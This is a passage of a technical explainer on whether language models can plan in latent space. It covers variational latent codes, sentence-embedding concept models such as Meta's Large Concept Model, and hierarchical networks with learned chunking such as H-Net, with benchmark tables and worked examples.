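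A vector that never changes can't represent a series of subgoals, so the improvement doesn't come from following a plan. The training may still produce vectors with useful information about sentence order, though that isn't evidence of planning. A simple classifier using these vectors was 89% accurate at judging whether two sentences ten apart in a restaurant conversation were in the right order, compared with 76% using GPT-2's hidden states.

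Conversations with a set target may suit the bridge better, because their end point is known. *Dialogue Planning via Brownian Bridge Stochastic Process for Goal-directed Proactive Dialogue* (2023) predicts how many steps a conversation needs to reach its target and samples a bridge of that length. A decoder then turns the bridge into a dialogue plan.

### How much should the plan hold?

The Free Transformer returns to the variational objective. Fleuret argues that an ordinary Transformer makes no decisions except which tokens to write. When it writes a film review, it doesn't first choose whether the review will be positive or negative. It has to keep inferring the type from the words so far, and a few misleading words can make it infer the wrong one. A latent variable could instead set the type once, at the start.

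The design adds a code at each token position, halfway through the layers. There are 65,536 possible codes, so each can hold up to 16 bits. During training, an extra block reads the whole text and selects the codes. When the model writes new text, a random number generator picks them, and the remaining layers combine each code with what the model has computed from the text. The extra block adds about 3% to the computation needed for training.

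To prevent collapse, Fleuret uses a method called free bits, which penalizes the divergence at each token only above a chosen threshold. The encoder can then pass on a little information without a penalty, so an empty code no longer has to give the lowest loss.

A small experiment shows how much depends on the threshold. Each training string consisted of 64 underscores, with one letter repeated eight times at a random position and exclamation marks scattered at random. Fleuret then generated several strings from the same codes to see what they had in common:

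| Free bits per token | What the codes held |
|---|---|
| 1/64 | Almost nothing, so the model acted like an ordinary Transformer |
| 1/8 | The position of the repeated letter |
| 1 | The position and the exclamation marks |
| 8 | The whole string, and generation failed |

With 1/8 of a bit, the code worked like a simple plan for where to put the letters. With 8 bits, the encoder copied the text into the codes, and the decoder never learned to write without them.

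Fleuret also trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, allowing half a bit per token. Accuracy rose from 26.8% to 29.9% on a programming test, from 59.2% to 62.3% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and from 70.7% to 74.8% on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K it rose only from 32.1% to 33.1%, and on several other tests it stayed the same or fell slightly.

The scores are also noisy. In shorter runs of the 8-billion-parameter model, CommonsenseQA accuracy was 35.6% without codes, 29.2% with a quarter of a bit, 45.0% with half a bit and 34.6% with one bit. The threshold itself seems unlikely to cause such jumps. But the gains in the longest run persist when Fleuret averages over the last third of training, so a modest benefit is plausible.

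It is unclear whether the large model's codes work as plans, because only the experiment with underscores examined what the codes contained. The codes are also chosen at random, so a code can settle something that the text leaves open, such as the type of a review, but the model can't pick one to suit a particular maths problem.

*Scalable Language Models with Posterior Inference of Latent Thought Vectors* (2025) introduces Latent Thought Models, in which a set of vectors guides the decoder. Training quickly adjusts the distribution of the vectors for each text and slowly adjusts the decoder that all texts share. These are speeds of learning, unrelated to networks whose parts run at different speeds. The paper reports better perplexity than conventional language models, and that further gains are possible from using a smaller model with more inference steps. This suggests that the vectors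 help predict text, but they could do so by storing style or topic rather than a plan.

Newer work tries to improve the prior as well. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) trains the encoder and decoder jointly with a diffusion model, which learns to produce the latent vectors by gradually removing noise. The method also adds noise to the vectors before the decoder receives them, so the decoder can't depend on tiny details.

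Not every latent variable is meant as a plan. *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) puts sampled variables inside the Transformer's feed-forward steps. These variables make individual activations probabilistic, but the design doesn't require them to guide several later steps.

### A controller inside a sequence model

The best evidence that a model can learn controllable subgoals from unlabelled data comes from simulated movement. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained small models to predict the next action in recordings of agents that visited coloured squares in a set order. The recordings contained what each agent observed and did, but not its goals or rewards.

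In one environment, an agent moves around a 7 × 7 grid with eight coloured squares and four walls. The squares form four fixed pairs, each of which is one subgoal. The training tasks have three subgoals in a row and the test task has six, partly in new combinations. In the other environment, the ant, a simulated four-legged robot, has to control eight joints to walk between four colours. The training tasks there have three subgoals and the test task has four.

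The team first looked for subgoals in the hidden states of the grid model, a six-layer Transformer. A linear probe identified the current subgoal with about 30% accuracy in the early layers and about 50% from the middle onwards. The team then froze the model and trained one matrix U for each subgoal, which changes the hidden state e to e + Ue. When they switched on the right matrices in the right order, the model solved the longer test tasks with a high success rate. The matrices worked best near the middle layer.

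That experiment used labels for the subgoals. To do without them, the researchers added a second network, the metacontroller, which creates the matrices itself. During training, it reads a whole recording and proposes a code of eight numbers at each moment. A switch β, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the proposal to accept:

new code = β × proposed code + (1 − β) × previous code

The metacontroller keeps the old code when β is 0 and replaces it with the proposal when β is 1. Another part of the metacontroller turns the code into a matrix U. Training again uses the variational objective, which rewards predicting the agent's actions and penalizes codes that stray from a standard bell curve. Without labels, the metacontroller learned to keep β near 0 until the agent moved on to its next subgoal, when β jumped to nearly 1.

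Freezing the base model was essential. When the researchers trained both networks together, the code usually switched only once, at the start, and the division into subgoals disappeared. This problem is similar to posterior collapse, except that the code can still carry information. The objective rewards good predictions whether or not the plan has useful parts.

The last step was reinforcement learning on the test tasks, with a single reward for completing the whole sequence. A new network that uses only past information replaces the part of the metacontroller that needs the whole recording, and it learns which codes to choose. The base model then carries out each code until the next switch. Kobayashi and colleagues call this method internal RL and report a high success rate, although the ant's scores are relative to an expert that succeeded only 70% of the time.

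Ordinary reinforcement learning, which varies individual actions, failed to learn within a million attempts. The pretrained model solved the task by chance only about once in a million tries, so it almost never received a reward. An older hierarchical method also failed. A version of internal RL that had to pick a new code at every step failed too, which suggests that learning depended on keeping the same code for a whole subgoal.

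Individual codes had a weaker effect, and most attempts to steer the ant with them failed. When the team inserted a code for a particular colour partway through a run, the ant reached that colour 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the code. For moves between two colours that never followed each other in training, the code raised success from 10% to 24%.

These environments are much simpler than language. Each has just four subgoals with clear boundaries, one test sequence, and a program that checks whether the agent succeeded. An article or a proof has no fixed list of subgoals, its parts often overlap, and success is harder to check. The researchers leave language models to future work.

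*MetaCtrl* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for language, with a trained controller and a frozen model that does the reasoning. The controller reads the problem and the reasoning so far, then picks one of a fixed set of actions before the model continues. Training rewards correct answers and short reasoning. But this controller acts between stretches of written text, so the paper doesn't test whether a language model's hidden states contain subgoals that a controller could switch on in the same way.

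## Can a model plan in sentence meanings instead of words?

The planner of Cornille and colleagues picks a category for the next sentence, and an ordinary language model then writes the sentence from that category and all the earlier words. In Meta's Large Concept Model, from December 2024, the higher level determines much more of the sentence. It predicts a sentence embedding, a vector that represents the meaning of a whole sentence, and a separate decoder turns each vector into words. Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024), in *Large Concept Models*, compare this to a researcher who prepares a talk as a series of ideas and finds the words while speaking. They call the units "concepts", but in their experiments each concept is a sentence.

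### From sentences to vectors and back

The vectors come from SONAR, an encoder and a decoder that *SONAR* (2023) introduced. *SPARTA* (2025), which uses SONAR to paraphrase text, reports that each has 24 Transformer layers. The encoder averages its outputs over all the tokens in a sentence, as *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings* (2025) explains. The result is a single vector of 1,024 numbers, and the decoder has to rebuild the sentence from that vector alone.

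SONAR learned to translate between English and 200 languages, to repair corrupted sentences, and to give similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning. A French sentence and its English translation therefore have similar vectors, and the decoder can produce either sentence from the same vector.

To use the Large Concept Model, a program splits a text into sentences and encodes each one as a vector. A Transformer reads the vectors so far and predicts the next. The program appends the prediction and repeats the procedure until a predicted vector comes close to the one for the sentence "End of text." Training changes the Transformer but not SONAR. The Transformer never receives words as input, and it can predict another sentence's vector before the decoder has turned the previous one into words.

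### Why regression averages incompatible sentences

The simplest version uses regression. It outputs one vector, and training minimises the squared distance between that vector and the real next sentence's vector.

Suppose half of all stories that reach the sentence "Mia opened the letter from the university" continue with "They had accepted her" and the other half with "They had rejected her." If the vectors for these two continuations lie at +1 and −1 on a line, a model that always predicts +1 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. A model that always predicts 0 has a squared error of 1 every time. Training to minimise squared error therefore favours the midpoint, which matches neither sentence. A token-level model avoids this problem because it can give "accepted" and "rejected" a probability of 50% each and then pick one.

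*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) tests what the SONAR decoder writes at the midpoint between two sentence embeddings. One review called the food terrible and the service slow, and the other called the food excellent and the service prompt. Halfway between them, the decoder wrote that the food was excellent and the service slow, which is fluent but contradicts both reviews.

Barrault and colleagues tried two ways to avoid averaging, the first of which is diffusion. Training adds random noise to the real next vector, and the network learns to recover the clean vector from the noisy one and the earlier sentences. To generate a sentence, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in 40 steps. In Mia's story, the best first guess is still 0. But once the partly cleaned value drifts towards +1, an acceptance is more likely than a rejection, so later steps move it further towards +1.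 Different starting noise can lead to a different ending. The "one-tower" version uses a single network for everything, while the "two-tower" version uses one network to read the earlier sentences and another to remove the noise.

The other approach, quantisation, builds the vector from entries in 64 learned lists of 8,192 each. The first entry gives a rough approximation, and each later one corrects part of the remaining error. The model can learn to predict either the number of the next entry or the target vector, and it can sample from the entries much as an ordinary model samples from tokens.

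The table compares versions with about 1.6 billion parameters. The first distance is between the predicted vector and the real next sentence in a short story. The second is measured after decoding the predicted vector into text and encoding that text again. For the last two columns, the team fine-tuned the models to write stories. ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference text's word sequence reappears in the output, and an automatic scorer rated coherence from 0 to 1.

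| Version | Distance before decoding | Distance after decoding | ROUGE-L | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.177 | 0.237 | 23.7 | 0.48 |
| Diffusion, one tower | 0.236 | 0.236 | 33.4 | 0.97 |
| Diffusion, two towers | 0.233 | 0.231 | 33.6 | 0.94 |
| Quantised, predicts vectors | 0.236 | 0.237 | 30.9 | 0.85 |
| Quantised, predicts entry numbers | 0.240 | 0.246 | 28.0 | 0.70 |
| Token-level model | – | – | 34.9 | 0.98 |

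The regression model predicted the vector closest to the real one, which is what its training rewards, but this advantage disappeared once the decoder turned the vector into a sentence. Barrault and colleagues suspect that the model averages several plausible next sentences, and its low coherence score fits that explanation. Diffusion largely solved the problem, but a 1.4-billion-parameter token-level model trained on the same data still did slightly better than every sentence-level version.

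### How many steps does a 25-sentence text take?

The team then trained a two-tower model with 7 billion parameters on 2.7 trillion tokens, or 142.4 billion sentences. At about 19 tokens per sentence, a 25-sentence text has about 475 tokens. A token-level model makes about 475 predictions to write it, while the concept model makes 25, plus one for the end marker.

But each of those 25 predictions takes a lot of sequential computation. For each sentence, the 7-billion-parameter model runs 5 layers for reading and then 14 layers for removing noise, which it repeats 40 times, for a total of 565 layers. For 25 sentences, that is about 14,100 layers in sequence. A token-level model with 32 layers, such as Llama 3.1 8B, needs 475 × 32 = 15,200. The SONAR decoder also has to write all 475 tokens, although it can work on the 25 sentences in parallel.

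The sentence-level model saves computation mainly because attention compares 25 positions instead of 475. Barrault and colleagues calculate that it therefore uses less computation than a token-level model unless sentences are shorter than about ten tokens. Their estimate counts arithmetic operations, not running time.

### Summaries, expansions and other languages

Barrault and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on instructions, then compared it with three token-level models of similar size. The models summarised news articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, summarised documents of about 5,000 words to a set fraction of their length, and expanded the news summaries into longer texts. The table gives ROUGE-L scores.

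| Task | Concept model | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, CNN/DailyMail | 36.5 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 31.1 |
| Summary, XSum | 23.7 | 20.4 | 21.2 | 18.2 |
| Long document to 5% | 26.9 | 37.7 | 21.4 | 25.2 |
| Long document to 20% | 31.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 33.3 |
| Expansion, CNN/DailyMail | 30.9 | 37.8 | 34.2 | 35.5 |
| Expansion, XSum | 23.8 | 28.8 | 29.3 | 17.9 |

The concept model did best on short news summaries, where it beat all three. T5, a smaller model that the team tuned for summarising, scored slightly higher than the concept model on CNN/DailyMail, at 37.6, but only 17.1 on XSum.

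The concept model did less well on other measures, even for the short summaries. A fluency classifier gave it 0.77 on CNN/DailyMail and gave the three token-level models 0.96 or more. Barrault and colleagues say that such classifiers may give higher scores to the style of language models, since the human-written summaries scored only 0.85. This can't be the whole explanation, because the human summaries still scored higher than the concept model's on fluency and on capturing the main ideas.

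Llama was furthest ahead on long texts, where a model that plans whole sentences should have its biggest advantage. The concept model was trained on few long documents, and Barrault and colleagues suggest that Llama's training data may have included the test material. When the models expanded CNN/DailyMail summaries, the concept model's fluency fell to 0.47, while the token-level models scored between 0.84 and 0.96.

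The concept model was tested on news summaries in 42 languages, though it was trained only in English. It scored above 20 in languages such as Burmese, Hausa and Welsh, and 30.4 in Vietnamese. SONAR had already learned these languages, so the result shows that the sentence predictor can work with vectors from languages missing from its own training.

Across the six test languages that both models officially support, the concept model averaged 20.2 and Llama 19.7. English accounts for nearly all of that difference, at 23.5 against 20.7. Both models average about 19.5 on the other five languages, which is a respectable result for the concept model because it had no training in them.

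### Small errors in the vector

A slightly wrong vector can decode into a sentence with a very different meaning. Barrault and colleagues call such vectors fragile. They added noise to the vectors of 50 million pieces of text, decoded them and compared the results with the originals. Longer sentences lost their meaning more easily, and so did links, references, identification codes and numbers. Fine-tuning the decoder on noisy vectors made it more robust.

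SONAR's training explains part of the problem. Its encoder learned from fairly short sentences in translations to place close paraphrases near each other. The training did not guarantee how loosely related sentences would be arranged, and predicting what comes next depends on those looser relations.

Sentences are also much harder to predict than tokens. A vocabulary has around 100,000 tokens, and each occurs many times in the training data, whereas most sentences in a large collection occur only once. Diffusion doesn't directly give probabilities for the possible sentences, so the model can't easily compare several continuations and keep the best. Barrault and colleagues expect this to hurt performance most in tasks that need exact answers, such as maths and code.

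*SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) keeps the SONAR vectors but changes the training. The model predicts one vector without diffusion, and the frozen decoder uses it to assign a probability to each word of the real next sentence. Training adjusts the model to make those words more likely. A vector close to the correct one therefore scores well only if the decoder gives the right words a high probability.

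The team trained every type of model on simple children's stories, with the same depth and width, and GPT-4o graded the results out of ten:

| Model | Grammar | Coherence | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Diffusion | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Token-level model | 9.1 | 8.1 | 7.0 |

SONAR-LLM clearly beat both versions of Meta's design, but the token-level model was about two points better still. Diffusion also did much worse in this comparison than in Meta's own tests, where its stories were almost as coherent as a token-level model's. Dragunov and colleagues used Meta's code, but their largest models here had fewer than a billion parameters and a much narrower training set, so diffusion may need larger models and broader training data.

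In another test, SONAR-LLM had to find a particular number in a long text and repeat it exactly. It succeeded 21.6% of the time with a frozen decoder and 41% when training could adjust the decoder too. On ordinary summaries, adjusting the decoder made no significant difference. So the frozen vectors capture the gist of a sentence well enough, but they are a poor way to carry exact details from one step of a calculation to the next.

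### Concepts of four tokens

ConceptLM avoids this problem by adding a higher level to a complete token-level model. In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) group neighbouring tokens into chunks of exactly four, which the higher level processes at a slower rate. Some other models instead learn where each chunk should end.

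Near the start of the network, ConceptLM averages the hidden states of each group of four tokens. Two extra Transformer layers use these averages to predict the next one. They build the predicted vector in segments, each a blend of entries from its own learned list of 64. With 12 segments, the lists allow 64¹² combinations. The model then adds the predicted vector to the hidden states it uses to predict the next tokens.

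Liu and colleagues call these concepts discrete, but the prediction is a weighted blend of entries, and training minimises its squared distance from the real average. This brings back the averaging that spoiled Meta's regression model. It should do less harm here, because the token-level layers still predict each new word using every earlier one.

Adding layers usually improves a model, so the fair comparison is with a token-level model that also has two extra layers. ContextLM is another useful baseline because it has a similar higher level but no explicit list of concepts. The table gives average accuracy (%) on nine tests for models based on GPT-2.

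| Parameters | Plain | Two more token layers | ContextLM | ConceptLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 40.6 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 42.3 |
| 774 million | 42.8 | 42.8 | 43.9 | 44.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.9 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 45.1 |

ConceptLM beat the model with two more token layers by 0.9 to 1.6 points, but it beat ContextLM by only 0.1 to 0.4. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from processing the text in groups, and very little from giving the model a vocabulary of concepts to predict. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, Liu and colleagues kept the architecture but removed the two concept training objectives, and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 39.6%.

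The gain almost vanished when the researchers added the higher level to Llama 3.1 8B and trained it on 9.6 billion more tokens. ConceptLM averaged 47.6% on four tests, compared with 47.5% for the original model after the same extra training and 47.2% for the version with two more token layers. New layers may need more training to become useful. ConceptLM did train 11% faster than the version with extra token layers, because its new layers process only a quarter as many positions.

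In *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, the Intern-NCP Team (2026) trained a much larger successor from scratch, with 8.9 billion parameters, on 5.73 trillion tokens. It scored 2.45 points higher on average than OLMo 3 7B, a token-level model trained on the same data, and 6 points higher on GSM8K maths problems. But it also has more parameters than OLMo and extra connections between its layers. Compared with a token-level model of its own size, it reached nearly the same training loss with 85% of the computation. This makes it more efficient but isn't evidence of better planning.

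Work on predicting concepts has since also moved away from fixed groups. *Conceptizer* (2026) keeps the model's tokens and takes its concepts from words that could replace the next word in context. The paper contrasts this with CoCoMix, which predicts features that a separate network has found in a model's hidden states.

### Planning, or prediction in larger units?

A sentence vector is a plan in a weak sense, because it shapes every word the decoder generates from it. But it specifies the sentence almost completely, and the decoder can often rebuild the original wording. The vector for "Alyana is 6" already contains the result, whereas a subgoal such as "find Alyana's age" leaves open how to do so.

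The Large Concept Model also chooses its sentences in order, as other models choose tokens, and nothing in its basic design represents where the text should go after the next sentence. By Hanna and Ameisen's standard, a plan for the tenth sentence would also have to influence the ninth. The model's hidden states could contain information about later sentences, as those of a token-level model can, but Barrault and colleagues report no test for it. Predicting the next sentence vector is therefore best described as prediction in larger units. The same applies to ConceptLM, whose concepts extend only about three words ahead, even though Liu and colleagues write that it "implicitly implements planning before generation".

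In their last experiment, Barrault and colleagues added explicit planning to their concept model. A program divided texts into paragraphs of fewer than ten sentences, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a short description of each paragraph's topic, and SONAR turned the descriptions into plan vectors. The concept model learned to predict a special "break" vector at the end of a paragraph, then a plan vector, and then the sentences of the next paragraph.

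This is closer to real planning, because one vector guides several sentences without fixing their content. Llama rated the coherence of the resulting stories at 2.82 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.74 for a model of the same size trained on the same texts without plans. The difference is statistically significant but small, about an eighth of the typical variation between stories.

Even that small gain may not come from the model following the plans. The descriptions gave the model extra information from Llama during training, and Llama was also the judge. A better test would replace a plan vector with one for a different topic and check whether the next paragraph changes topic too.

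## How do networks with several processing speeds work?

ConceptLM's higher level runs once every four tokens, regardless of their content. Networks with faster and slower parts are much older than ConceptLM. *Gated Feedback Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) credits El Hihi and Bengio with first showing, in 1995, that a network learns long-range patterns more easily when its units form groups with different timescales. Engineers originally set the speeds by hand, but many newer networks learn when to run the slower part.

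### Fixed clocks

The early designs are recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and compute a new hidden state from each item and the previous state. Training traces errors back through all of these updates, and the error signal tends to fade on the way. A part of the network that updates less often goes through fewer updates between distant events, so less of the signal is lost.

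Koutník, Greff and colleagues (2014), in *A Clockwork RNN*, divide the hidden units into modules and give each module a clock period. A module updates only when the number of the time step is divisible by its period, and otherwise keeps its old values. With periods of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the first eight steps look like this:

| Time step | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 4 | Period 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
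| 1 | Update | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | Update | Update | Keep | Keep |
| 3 | Update | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 4 | Update | Update | Update | Keep |
| 5 | Update | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 6 | Update | Update | Keep | Keep |
| 7 | Update | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 8 | Update | Update | Update | Update |

The four modules make 15 updates in total, compared with 32 if they all ran at every step.

Each module reads its own previous state and those of slower modules, but not those of faster ones. The period-1 module therefore reads all four states, while the period-8 module reads only its own. Each module reads the input only at the steps when it updates, so the period-8 module doesn't read the inputs at steps 1 to 7. Those inputs can't reach it through the faster modules either, because it doesn't read their states. Its own state can give the faster modules context, but it can't summarise what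 they compute.

Koutník and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary recurrent network and an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores. In one task, networks with about the same number of weights had to reproduce 7 milliseconds of music without any input. The largest clockwork network had an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.04 for the LSTM and 0.46 for the ordinary network. In the other task, which was to recognise 25 spoken words, the clockwork network had an error rate of 16.8%, compared with 34.2% for the LSTM and 66.8% for the ordinary network. The researchers call these experiments preliminary, and the speech data contained only 175 recordings.

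Fixed clocks work less well when events happen at irregular times. *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) tested a clockwork network with periods of 1, 4 and 8 on a simulated robot task. The network made reasonable predictions on ordinary test data but had a high error on data meant to test generalisation. It overfitted to the timing of actions in the training data even more than other recurrent networks did.

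### Update, copy and flush

Words and phrases vary in length, so a fixed clock will often run in the middle of one. Chung, Ahn and Bengio (2016), in *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks*, let the network learn when its slower layers should run. Every layer except the top one has a boundary detector, which outputs 1 when a segment ends and 0 otherwise. Nobody labels the segments. At each step, a layer does one of three things:

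| Did this layer end a segment at the previous step? | Does the layer below end a segment now? | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Copy: keep the state unchanged |
| No | Yes | Update: combine the state with the summary from below |
| Yes | Yes or no | Flush: clear the stored memory and start a new segment |

The bottom layer receives a new character at every step, so it only updates or flushes, as *Revisiting the Hierarchical Multiscale LSTM* (2018) explains. The top layer has no boundary detector and only updates or copies.

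Suppose the network reads "red car" and the bottom layer's detector outputs 1 at the space. The middle layer keeps its state unchanged during "red", and at the space it takes in a summary of the word. At the "c", the bottom layer flushes and receives the middle layer's state as context for the new word. Information moves up when a segment ends and down when the next one starts. The network predicts the next character from all three layers.

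A detector that outputs only 0 or 1 is hard to train because training normally relies on calculating how a slight change to each weight would affect the error. Such a change usually leaves the output the same, so the calculated effect is zero and doesn't show how to adjust the weight. At the threshold, the output jumps and the effect can't be calculated this way.

Chung and colleagues use a straight-through estimator to get around this. The network uses the hard 0 or 1 when it runs, but training calculates changes as if the detector's output rose along a ramp. The resulting signal is biased because the network didn't actually use the ramp. They reduce the bias by making the ramp steeper as training goes on.

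On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, the network needed 1.24 bits to encode each character (lower is better). It needed 1.25 bits with a fixed ramp and 1.27 when the detector could output fractions, so hard boundaries helped only slightly. In the same comparison, an LSTM needed 1.29 bits and a clockwork network 1.40, which suggests that fixed clocks suit text poorly.

The bottom layer often placed boundaries at or just after spaces, and sometimes inside words, as between "tele" and "phone". The middle layer's segments were harder to interpret. One was "want to move their telephones a", which stops just before the word that "a" goes with. Over 270 characters, the bottom layer changed its state 270 times, the middle layer 56 times and the top layer 9 times.

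### H-Net: scoring a boundary

*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) replaces the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with learned boundaries. Its model, H-Net, reads raw bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character takes three.

H-Net has a small encoder that processes every byte, a much larger main network that runs once per chunk, and a small decoder that predicts the next byte. The main network is usually a Transformer. The encoder and decoder consist mainly of Mamba-2 layers, which compress all the input so far into a fixed-size state.

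After the encoder has produced a vector for each byte, H-Net compares neighbouring vectors. Learned matrices turn the current byte's vector into q and the previous byte's vector into k. The boundary score is:

p = ½ × (1 − cosine similarity of q and k)

The cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the score runs from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 starts a new chunk, and the first byte always has a score of 1. The main network receives only the vectors at the boundaries. These vectors can still carry information about earlier bytes, because the encoder has already processed those bytes.

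The next table applies this to the string "big cat". The scores and the main network's results are invented, and each result is a single number here rather than a vector.

| Byte | Cosine similarity | Score | New chunk? | Main network's result | Value passed to the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | – | 1.0 | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| i | 0.8 | 0.1 | No | – | 10 |
| g | 0.6 | 0.2 | No | – | 10 |
| space | −0.8 | 0.9 | Yes | 20 | 19 |
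| c | 0.4 | 0.3 | No | – | 19 |
| a | −0.2 | 0.6 | Yes | 30 | 25.6 |
| t | 0.8 | 0.1 | No | – | 25.6 |

The main network runs three times instead of seven. The decoder also receives the encoder's vector for each byte, so it still has information about the spelling.

The last column repeats each chunk's value until the next boundary. When a boundary falls at a space, the decoder uses the new chunk to predict the first letter of the next word. *SOMBRERO* (2026), which measures where H-Net's boundaries fall, explains that this boundary provides extra computation for that letter. The first letter is often the hardest to predict, and the rest of the word gets easier.

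### Smoothing and the compression target

The main network's second result is 20, but the decoder receives 19. H-Net blends each new result with the previous smoothed value, using the boundary score as the weight:

smoothed value = p × new result + (1 − p) × previous smoothed value

At the space, this gives 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19. At the "a", where the score is lower, it gives 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 19 = 25.6.

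Smoothing helps solve the training problem that Chung and colleagues faced. If the score at the "a" rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the smoothed value rises from 25.6 to 25.71, and the training algorithm can calculate whether this improves the predictions. If a value closer to 19 would work better, the algorithm lowers the score, and the boundary disappears once the score drops below 0.5. H-Net also uses a straight-through estimator, which rewards confident scores. In an experiment without smoothing, the number of chunks fluctuated severely during training and the predictions got much worse.

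Good predictions alone don't lead to a sensible number of chunks. The model could start one at almost every byte, which saves no computation, or make chunks so long that they lose important information. H-Net therefore adds a second loss for a target of one chunk per N bytes:

ratio loss = N / (N − 1) × [(N − 1) × F × G + (1 − F) × (1 − G)]

F is the fraction of bytes that start a chunk, and G is the average score. Training can't adjust F directly, because F counts yes-or-no decisions, but it can adjust G. The loss pushes G down when F is above the target of 1/N and up when F is below it. In "big cat", F is 3/7, or 0.43, and G is 0.46. If the target is one chunk per three bytes (N = 3), F is too high, so the loss, which is 1.05, pushes the scores down. This loss has a weight of only 0.03 in the total loss, so the model can still use more chunks where the text is harder to predict.

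The main network can itself be another H-Net, with its own encoder, boundary scores and decoder. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) notes that the compression ratios multiply. Two levels with a target of 3 each should therefore give chunks of about nine bytes, but Hwang and colleagues got about seven. They trained models with up to two levels.

### How H-Net compares with a tokenised Transformer

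Hwang and colleagues trained all the models in the next table on the same text, with nearly the same computation per byte. The Transformer used GPT-2's tokenizer. Accuracy (%) is an average over seven tests, mostly of common sense and science knowledge. Of the two versions without learned boundaries, one starts a new chunk every six bytes and the other starts one at spaces and similar characters.

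| Size | Model | Bytes per chunk or token | Parameters | Bits per byte | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Transformer | 4.6 | 760 million | 0.756 | 53.3 |
| | H-Net, every six bytes | 6.0 | 850 million | 0.780 | 51.6 |
| | H-Net, spaces | 6.0 | 850 million | 0.755 | 53.4 |
| | H-Net, one learned level | 4.8 | 680 million | 0.755 | 53.6 |
| | H-Net, two learned levels | 7.0 | 870 million | 0.743 | 55.5 |
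| Larger | Transformer | 4.6 | 1.3 billion | 0.730 | 55.5 |
| | H-Net, spaces | 6.0 | 1.6 billion | 0.726 | 57.1 |
| | H-Net, one learned level | 4.7 | 1.3 billion | 0.728 | 56.2 |
| | H-Net, two learned levels | 6.9 | 1.6 billion | 0.715 | 58.2 |

With one level of chunking, learning the boundaries made little difference in English. Learned boundaries did as well as splitting at spaces in the smaller models and slightly worse in the larger ones, though the models that split at spaces had about a quarter more parameters. The learned boundaries mostly fell at spaces anyway. Fixed groups of six bytes did clearly worse, so making chunks follow the text does help.

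The two-level models did best at both sizes, and the smaller one was as accurate as the larger Transformer. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptMoE*, object that H-Net's experiments match computation but not the number of parameters, and that the models also differ in whether they read bytes or tokens. The two-level models do have more parameters than the Transformers. But they also beat the models that split at spaces, by 2.1 and 1.1 points, and those models read bytes and have about as many parameters as the two-level models. So neither difference can explain the whole gain. The second level may account for the rest, or learned boundaries may only help when there are two levels. Testing a two-level model with rule-based boundaries would help to separate these explanations.

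Learned boundaries had a clearer advantage in Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words. On a test of what pronouns refer to, the two-level model scored 66.3%, the version that splits at spaces 62.9% and the Transformer 59.9%. The two H-Nets were almost equal at predicting code, and both did better than the Transformer.

H-Net was also more accurate on corrupted text. On a common-sense test with changes such as random capitals and missing letters, the smaller two-level model averaged 38.0% and the Transformer 30.9%. But models can read bytes without a hierarchy, and *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) found that models that process every byte in every layer beat several hierarchical designs on tests of character-level understanding. The hierarchical models were faster and used less memory, so the paper suggests alternating byte-level and word-level layers.

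Hwang and colleagues estimate that training with their code may take up to twice as long as training a model without levels, even when both use the same amount of computation, because the number of chunks keeps changing.

### Learned chunks of tokens

Other models keep the tokenizer and learn how to group the tokens. *Dynamic Large Concept Models* (2025), from ByteDance and several universities, describes a model that finds boundaries in its hidden states and merges the tokens between them into "concepts" of varying length. The model then does most of its computation on these concepts. Despite the name, it doesn't use Meta's sentence vectors. The paper reports an average improvement of 2.69% on 12 tests, with about 34% less computation when the model runs. However, Huang and colleagues, who also work at ByteDance, point out that the model has twice as many parameters as the baselines with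 matched computation.

ConceptMoE attempts a fairer test. It scores boundaries as H-Net does but uses a mixture of experts, a network in which only a few of many sub-networks run for each token. Merging tokens saves computation, which the model can use to run more of its existing sub-networks without changing the total number of parameters.

Under these conditions, ConceptMoE beat a standard mixture of experts by 0.9 points after language pretraining and by 2.3 points on tests with long texts. Learned chunks therefore seem to help even without extra parameters, but only modestly on ordinary text. Converting an existing model and repeating some of its layers produced a gain of 5.5 points, but the repeated layers also add depth, so the chunks may not account for the whole gain.

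Speed is the more obvious benefit. When the model merged two tokens into one on average, it processed long prompts up to 175% faster and generated text up to 117% faster. But the model can merge too many tokens on text that differs from its training data, and accuracy then drops sharply. To prepare the model for this, Huang and colleagues randomly change some boundaries during training, mostly those with scores near 0.5.

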